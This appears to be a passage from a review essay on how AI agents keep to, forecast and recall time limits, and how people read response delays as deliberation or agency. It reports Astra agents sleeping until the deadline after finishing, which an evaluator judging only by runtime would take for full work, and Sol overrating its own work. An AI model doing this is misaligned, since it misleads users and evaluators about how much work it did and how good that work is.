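Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It usually ran over the shortest time requested for each task, and on the longest it stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the request. An agent that ignored the request would make the same errors, so they don't require a distorted sense of time. They do resemble Vierordt's law (1868), the tendency of people to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, the slope of time taken against time requested was 0.77, compared with 0.16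 on other tasks.

Fable ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, two programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the programs on 34 tasks to test whether the programs caused the difference. Fable's slope rose from 0.07 to 0.23 and Astra's fell from 0.92 to 0.78, so most of the gap comes from the models.

Fable didn't always check its clock in time. It tended to think first and then count the requested time from its first look at the clock. On one chemistry question with a limit of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

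### Filling the time

An agent can end on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 158 Astra runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work.

The share is higher among longer tasks that involve using tools. Of the 49 such runs that Astra ended on time, 14 ended in sleep, apparently the same 14, and 24 ended in re-checking. Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the run in only 11. Fable was still doing such work in all four of its on-time runs on these tasks. An evaluator who looked only at runtimes would rate Astra far above Fable and not learn that Astra was idle for some of the time.

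Sleeping may be a reasonable use of the time, since further changes to a finished task could make the result worse and *AgentTime* told agents to work for the full period. The user may still want to know that the agent has finished, so they can stop it or give it another task. Re-checking is harder to judge than sleeping, because a check that finds nothing can still be useful.

More time seldom improved the result. The longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but Astra scored the same at both on 64% of tasks. Its score rose on 23%, which leaves about 13% where it fell. Each agent did each task only once at each length, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Results on individual tasks can still depend heavily on time. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

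### Forecasts of runtime

An agent's forecast of its own runtime is a self-report, like a model's stated confidence, and can be checked against the actual runtime. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long each task would take, then timed a separate run with no requested duration.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
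| Median runtime | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Astra was far better at keeping to a given time than at predicting how long it would need, because an agent with a clock can do the former without knowing anything about the task.

These errors are mostly the opposite of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which Roger Buehler and colleagues studied in 1994. Agents may overestimate because much of their training text on how long tasks take is about people. If so, they still adjust somewhat for the difference in speed. In an earlier test, Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

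Time forecasts can be right on average and still be of little use for judging how long a particular task will take. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks, and neither model's predictions changed much with the actual runtime. Opus seemed well calibrated because it happened to need 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 needed only 17.5 minutes on average, so its similar predictions were about four times too high.

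The same two models also overrated the quality of their work by about 20 percentage points on average. In a later test, Sol again overrated its work, sometimes giving itself more than 90% for programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, often by more than 10 points.

### Recollections of runtime

Reporting how long a finished task took should be easier for an agent, and usually it was. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent 23 tasks with no requested duration and asked after each run how long it had taken. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 when its transcript contained time cues, such as file timestamps and command durations, and 5.38 when it didn't. Without cues, Astra's and Fable's errors rose to about 2.6, which was 2.5 times Astra's error with cues and 1.9 times Fable's.

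The missing time cues may not explain the whole increase. The stripped transcripts also lacked the model's encrypted reasoning, which may take up nearly all the time on a science question. Without the ten science questions, the errors were only 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. Removing the timestamps but keeping the reasoning would show how much each contributes.

Astra also expressed uncertainty more often. In 29 of its 46 answers about stripped transcripts, it gave no number until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Fable did this in 8 answers. Sol gave a number every time and had the largest error, so a user would have had no warning that its numbers were guesses.

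Without a clock, a model can roughly judge elapsed time from the length of a transcript. Wang and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. With no timestamps, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and they mostly gave the length of the text as their reason. The researchers then added token counts and false timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, and counted an answer as right if it followed the timestamps. The reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 99.1% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B was right only 12.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so Qwen2.5-7B must usually have relied on length.

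Transcript length predicts runtime better in some systems than in others. In an early *AgentTime* study, the number of visible events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. Length can understate runtime because an agent that waits ten minutes for one command adds almost nothing to its transcript.

### Warnings that a budget won't be enough

An agent that will run out of tokens or money should warn the user early, while the user can still stop it or give it more. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They recorded five models solving puzzles, searching the web, programming and managing a simulated warehouse. For each turn, they replayed the recording up to that point, told the model how much it had used, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it needed. The model could also say the task was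 impossible. Answering didn't use up any of the budget, because the questions came after the recording.

A range scored points only if it contained the true figure, and narrower ranges scored more:

score = 1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost)

with a minimum of 0. If a task needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful, and so does a range of 1,050 to 1,100 because it misses.

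In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, gave ranges that contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time. Models that did better at a task did not always give better estimates. On web searches, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

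On runs that failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Warnings generally came in the last fifth, and some models gave no useful warning on certain tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 46% of its web searches and scored zero for detecting those failures, although it was the best of the five models at detecting failures on puzzles.

Stopping runs in response to these warnings saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This saving is surprisingly large if most warnings come so late. Some warnings may have come much earlier, or the savings may include tokens used beyond the budget, because the original recordings had no limit.

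These models underestimated what they would need, while the agents in *AgentTime* usually overestimated it. But the estimates were of tokens and other costs in one study and minutes in the other, and the studies mostly tested different models. Training data probably contains far more about how many minutes a job takes than about how many tokens it takes. Asking the same agent to estimate both for the same tasks would show whether it underestimates one and overestimates the other.

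Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgements. Training on examples raised its accuracy in predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the amount was harder, and even after further reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

### Training to finish on time

Models can also learn to use a timer. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from larger models, including ones that a model with a timer had written under various time limits. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on time. As with the games that kept running during training, a late answer earned nothing. A wrong answer in time earned a small fixed reward. A right answer in time earned more, including a bonus proportional to

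U = sin(π/2 × t/T)

where t is the time used and T is the limit. U is 0.71 if the model uses half of the time, 0.99 at 90% and 1 at the deadline. The bonus therefore encourages the model to use most of its time but gives it little reason to risk the last few seconds. It also pays more for a slow right answer than for a quick one, which could teach a model to fill time it doesn't need.

Ma and colleagues tested the trained model with a time limit on each question, set at three quarters of the time a run without a limit had taken. Late answers counted as wrong.

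| Test | Original, on time | Original, right | Trained, on time | Trained, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| MATH (easier mathematics) | 48.0% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

The trained model checked the timer on every question and wrote longer reasoning when it had more time. The original model's reasoning hardly changed with the limit. Most of the improvement in answering on time came from imitating the larger models. Imitation alone raised the share of answers on time to 46.7%, 48.0% and 56.0%. Reinforcement learning with the time reward added 6.6 points on AIME, 4 on GPQA-Diamond and nothing on MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without time limits, left the shares at 33.3%, 46.0% and 48.0%.

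In tasks with many actions, the best model for a deadline also depends on how long each action takes. Ma and colleagues tested models of different sizes on text adventure games. When actions took no time, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one in one of the games because it had time for more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, both models made a similar number of moves, and the larger one did better because it chose better moves.

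A model can answer on time without finishing its reasoning. If the AIME test had 30 problems, as the percentages suggest, the original model answered 9 in time and got 8 right, while the trained model answered 16 in time but got only 10 right. Barazandeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and others in which reasoning models under time pressure sometimes stopped reasoning and gave a wrong answer. The same may have happened here, or the additional problems may have been too hard for the trained model. Giving it unlimited time on the problems it got wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

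## Response time and the appearance of agency

Response time can mislead people about what a system did. An agent that sleeps until its hour is up takes as long as one that works for the whole hour, so a user who sees only the elapsed time might conclude that both did the same amount of work.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system deliberate? | A record of what it computes before it acts |
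| Do goals explain its behaviour best? | A comparison of possible explanations of its actions |
| Do observers think it chooses? | The observers' own reports |

Experiments on response time mostly study how observers judge a system's answers. They give only indirect evidence about the appearance of agency, because they usually measure whether an answer seems accurate, thoughtful or human, not whether the system seems to have chosen it.

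### Slow predictions by people and algorithms

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In several of them, people imagined working in sales and read forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants then rated each forecast's accuracy on a seven-point scale. These are the average ratings from the third study, which had 486 participants.

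| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

A delay raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by only 0.22 (p = 0.03). Participants thought that slow forecasts had taken more effort, whoever made them. However, 81% considered forecasting difficult for a person, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. The more effort they thought a colleague had made, the more accurate they expected the forecast to be. For the algorithm, perceived effort made no difference to the ratings, so it can't explain why its slow forecasts were rated lower. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug.

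If difficulty matters, a pause should make an algorithm's answer to a hard task seem more accurate. Researchers tested this in two experiments with 100 people each. They told participants that the forecaster had either nine or ten useful facts, which made the forecast easy, or only one or two, which made it hard. On hard forecasts, slow answers seemed more accurate than fast ones. On easy forecasts, they seemed less accurate in one experiment and about as accurate in the other. But a delay still helped human forecasters seem accurate more than it helped algorithms, so difficulty is only part of the explanation.

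The preference for fast algorithms also seems to grow with experience. When 236 people rated twelve football forecasts that were either all fast or all slow, the fast ones scored 0.44 points higher on the first forecast and 0.78 points higher on the last. In the final study, 200 people saw forecasts that were randomly assigned response times of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. Each person picked three and earned 5 pence for each correct one. They chose fast forecasts 63.5% of the time. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew the league better, so people may rely more on response time when they know less about the subject.

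However, in an additional experiment that described the forecaster's expertise as average, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate for both people and algorithms. StatCast also never computed for longer in any of these studies. The researchers only told participants how long it had taken, so the ratings show what people infer from a reported delay.

### Chatbots that wait before replying

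People seem to judge a pause differently in conversation. *Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) compared a customer-service chatbot that replied almost instantly with one that waited longer when its reply or the customer's message was more complex. The delays made the chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied.

Later experiments complicate this result. In a laboratory experiment with 202 people, reported in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2022), the same group found that a delay could have opposite effects depending on whether someone had used a chatbot before. *‘Please, Just Make Service Faster’* (2023) reports three online experiments in which human-like delays made people less willing to use a service chatbot. *Explaining the Wait* suggests that studies may disagree because users have no context for interpreting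 a delay, and tests messages that justify the delay.

Oded Nov's group at New York University tested newer chatbots on creative tasks and requests for advice. The researchers randomly assigned people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the same answers, according to Washington Square News (2026). People who waited 2 seconds tended to find the answers less thoughtful. Usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds, according to NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better*.

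Since the answers were the same, the delay alone must have made them seem more thoughtful. Tan, one of the researchers, says that people attribute the wait to the AI "deliberating". The result appears to contradict the StatCast results, but people may think advice and creative work are harder for a machine than forecasting, in which case the account by Efendić and colleagues would predict a benefit from waiting. People's expectations of AI may also have changed between 2020 and 2026, and neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

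Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that users might trust slower systems too much. A provider could, for example, cut a model's reasoning budget but hold back its answers until the usual nine seconds had passed. The answers to hard questions would probably get worse, but users might not notice because the wait would be the same.

### What people infer from a quick moral choice

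People tend to treat a quick moral decision as a sign of certainty. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One man decided quickly and the other only after long deliberation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quick man's certainty at 6.17 and the slow man's at 2.33. They judged the quick man's character to be worse than the slow man's if both kept the money, and better if both handed it in.

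In a second experiment, 553 students read about a decision, and the only detail they had about how it was made was the time it took. Pamela is a mother short of money whose wealthy employer offers to adopt her son and triple her salary. She has reason to suspect his intentions. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted after 3 seconds than after 3 days, and inferred that money mattered more to her. They judged her slightly more favourably if she refused quickly rather than slowly, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

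An earlier study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) found the opposite for bad decisions. In the study's story, a hospital director has to choose between paying for a child's surgery and buying equipment. Participants judged him more harshly for deliberating longer, whichever he chose. Critcher and colleagues repeated the version in which he lets the child die, using the same wording, with 181 students. These students judged him more harshly for deciding quickly (4.15 against 3.39 on a nine-point scale of punitiveness). Critcher and colleagues conclude that the original result was probably a fluke.

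People can read the same pause as doubt about a moral choice, effort on a forecast, or a fault in an algorithm. *Slow Lies* examines how they may also take a slow answer to a question as insincere. Efendić and colleagues point out that their participants trusted a colleague's fast forecasts less than slow ones, whereas they should have trusted them more if they had read slowness as doubt.

It is reasonable to take a quick choice as a sign of certainty if nothing forced the person to hurry. But a deadline lowers the amount of evidence a person needs to accumulate before deciding, so they may choose quickly on weak evidence. Similarly, a language model may answer quickly only because software cut off its chain of thought.

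Critcher and colleagues did not study decisions that people were forced to make quickly, but they suggest that observers might either excuse a bad choice made in a hurry or think it reveals what the person is really like. It is unclear which reaction observers would have to an AI system, and they may not know that it had a limit.

### Why a decider might believe it is free

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that a system that makes decisions generally can't know its decision before making it, even if physical laws fully determine the outcome. He thinks this is why people feel they have free will.

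His argument about decisions with a time limit adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Every decider answers numbered questions with yes or no. If it hasn't answered by the time limit, that counts as no, which works like a fallback action.

1. Suppose one program can predict any decider's answer to any question within the deciders' own time limit.
2. Use it to build a contrarian. Given question k, the contrarian predicts how decider k would answer that question, then gives the opposite answer.
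3. The contrarian also finishes in time, so it is one of the deciders and has a number, say 7.
4. Ask the contrarian question 7. It predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite, so the prediction was wrong. The program in step 1 therefore can't exist.

Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. According to the result Lloyd cites, a number of steps proportional to the square of the decider's time limit is enough (on the order of a million for a limit of 1,000 steps). If there is no time limit, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can work out in every case whether the decider will ever reach a decision.

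Lloyd turns this into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat doesn't meet these criteria because it has only two internal states and can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system does, since it assigns memory to itself and has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. He doesn't take this as evidence of consciousness.

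He also admits that a trivial program could give the right four answers by rote. A language model could have learned them from text about free will, so its answers would be weak evidence that it can model its own decisions.

The main problem with Lloyd's argument is that the proof covers deciders in general, while the feeling of freedom accompanies particular decisions. No program can predict every decider in time, but many deciders are easy to predict. Lloyd describes a restaurant where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the same dish, as his wife knew he would. He tells the story to show that a choice can be unknown to the person making it but obvious to someone else.

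However, the story also counts against his explanation. He or an observer could have used the rule "the same as last time" to predict his order much faster than he reached it by deliberating. So the proof can't explain why he didn't know what he would order, yet he still felt free. The language model that answered "Cleisthenes" wherever software stopped it was just as predictable, since forcing an answer at the start would have produced the same one with a small fraction of the computation.

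Lloyd could reply that a person feels free as long as they don't in fact predict their choice, even if they could. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim, which a mathematical proof can't establish. It also seems to have counterexamples. A parent may be certain in advance that they will refuse an offer like the one Pamela received, and still feel that they refuse freely. Researchers could test the claim by asking people to predict their choices before deliberating and then rate how free each choice felt.

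*Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) uses Lloyd's argument to explain free will as an illusion that comes from ignorance of ourselves. Lloyd leaves open whether free will is an illusion. People who think free will is possible in a deterministic world can see unpredictability as one of its features, while those who disagree can see unpredictability as the source of the illusion.

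### Testing whether goals explain behaviour

An observer can also ignore both response time and self-reports and look only at what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

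P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible agents, and M_d is the same for devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

| Movement | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
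|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 moves, when 36 were enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

So a system can plan badly and still look like an agent, as long as it reaches something hard to reach. Whether it looks like one also depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers. In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if agents could change their goals, but worse if they couldn't.

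A system does not have to deliberate to count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves fairly well.

Less planning time can still change whether a system appears to be an agent. Suppose a robot passes eight junctions in a maze. At each junction, one branch leads towards food and a lamp lights one branch. The lamp is on the left at four junctions and on the right at the other four, and it lights the food branch twice in each group. Given enough time, the robot searches the maze and takes the food branch at every junction. If it doesn't have time to search far enough, it follows the lamp.

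The agent explanation is that the robot wants food. If x of its n choices lead towards the food, the formula used by Orseau and colleagues, which averages over all possible error rates, becomes

M_g = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, x))

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. The device explanation is that the robot responds to the position of the lamp. It applies the same formula separately to the four junctions with the lamp on the left and the four with it on the right, with x as the number of left turns, and multiplies the two results.

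| Planning | M_g | M_d | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1/9 | 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900 | 99% |
| Shortened | 1/630 | 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 | 4% |

The robot wants food in both cases, but a time limit makes it look like a device that follows lamps. This conclusion can also change if the observer adds "wants to reach the lamp" as a second goal, with the same weight as food. The probability that the robot is an agent under shortened planning then rises from 4% to 58%.

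The test can also completely miss a change in planning. If the lamp marked the food branch at every junction, the robot would make the same choices with full and shortened planning. With food as the only goal, the probability that the robot is an agent would be 74% in both cases.

A model that deliberates a great deal can still look like the simplest possible device. If a model playing Frogger is still working out its route when a car hits the frog, the rule "never move" explains its behaviour perfectly.

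### Varying computation and delay together

None of these experiments both varied how much a system computed and measured whether observers thought it was choosing. Efendić and colleagues only described delays, and the chatbot experiments changed when a reply appeared. The studies that changed a model's reasoning budget measured its accuracy and confidence, not observers' impressions of it. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their test with human judgements but didn't do so.

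An experiment could combine these approaches by having a model answer the same questions with budgets of 500 and 8,000 tokens, storing the answers, and showing each one after either 2 or 9 seconds. Participants would see one of the four combinations and rate whether the system had considered alternatives and made a choice. If they judged only by the wait, the budget would not affect their ratings. If longer reasoning showed in the answers, the 8,000-token answers would get higher ratings even when shown after 2 seconds. Telling some participants about the token limit would also test whether people make allowances for a system that had to decide quickly.
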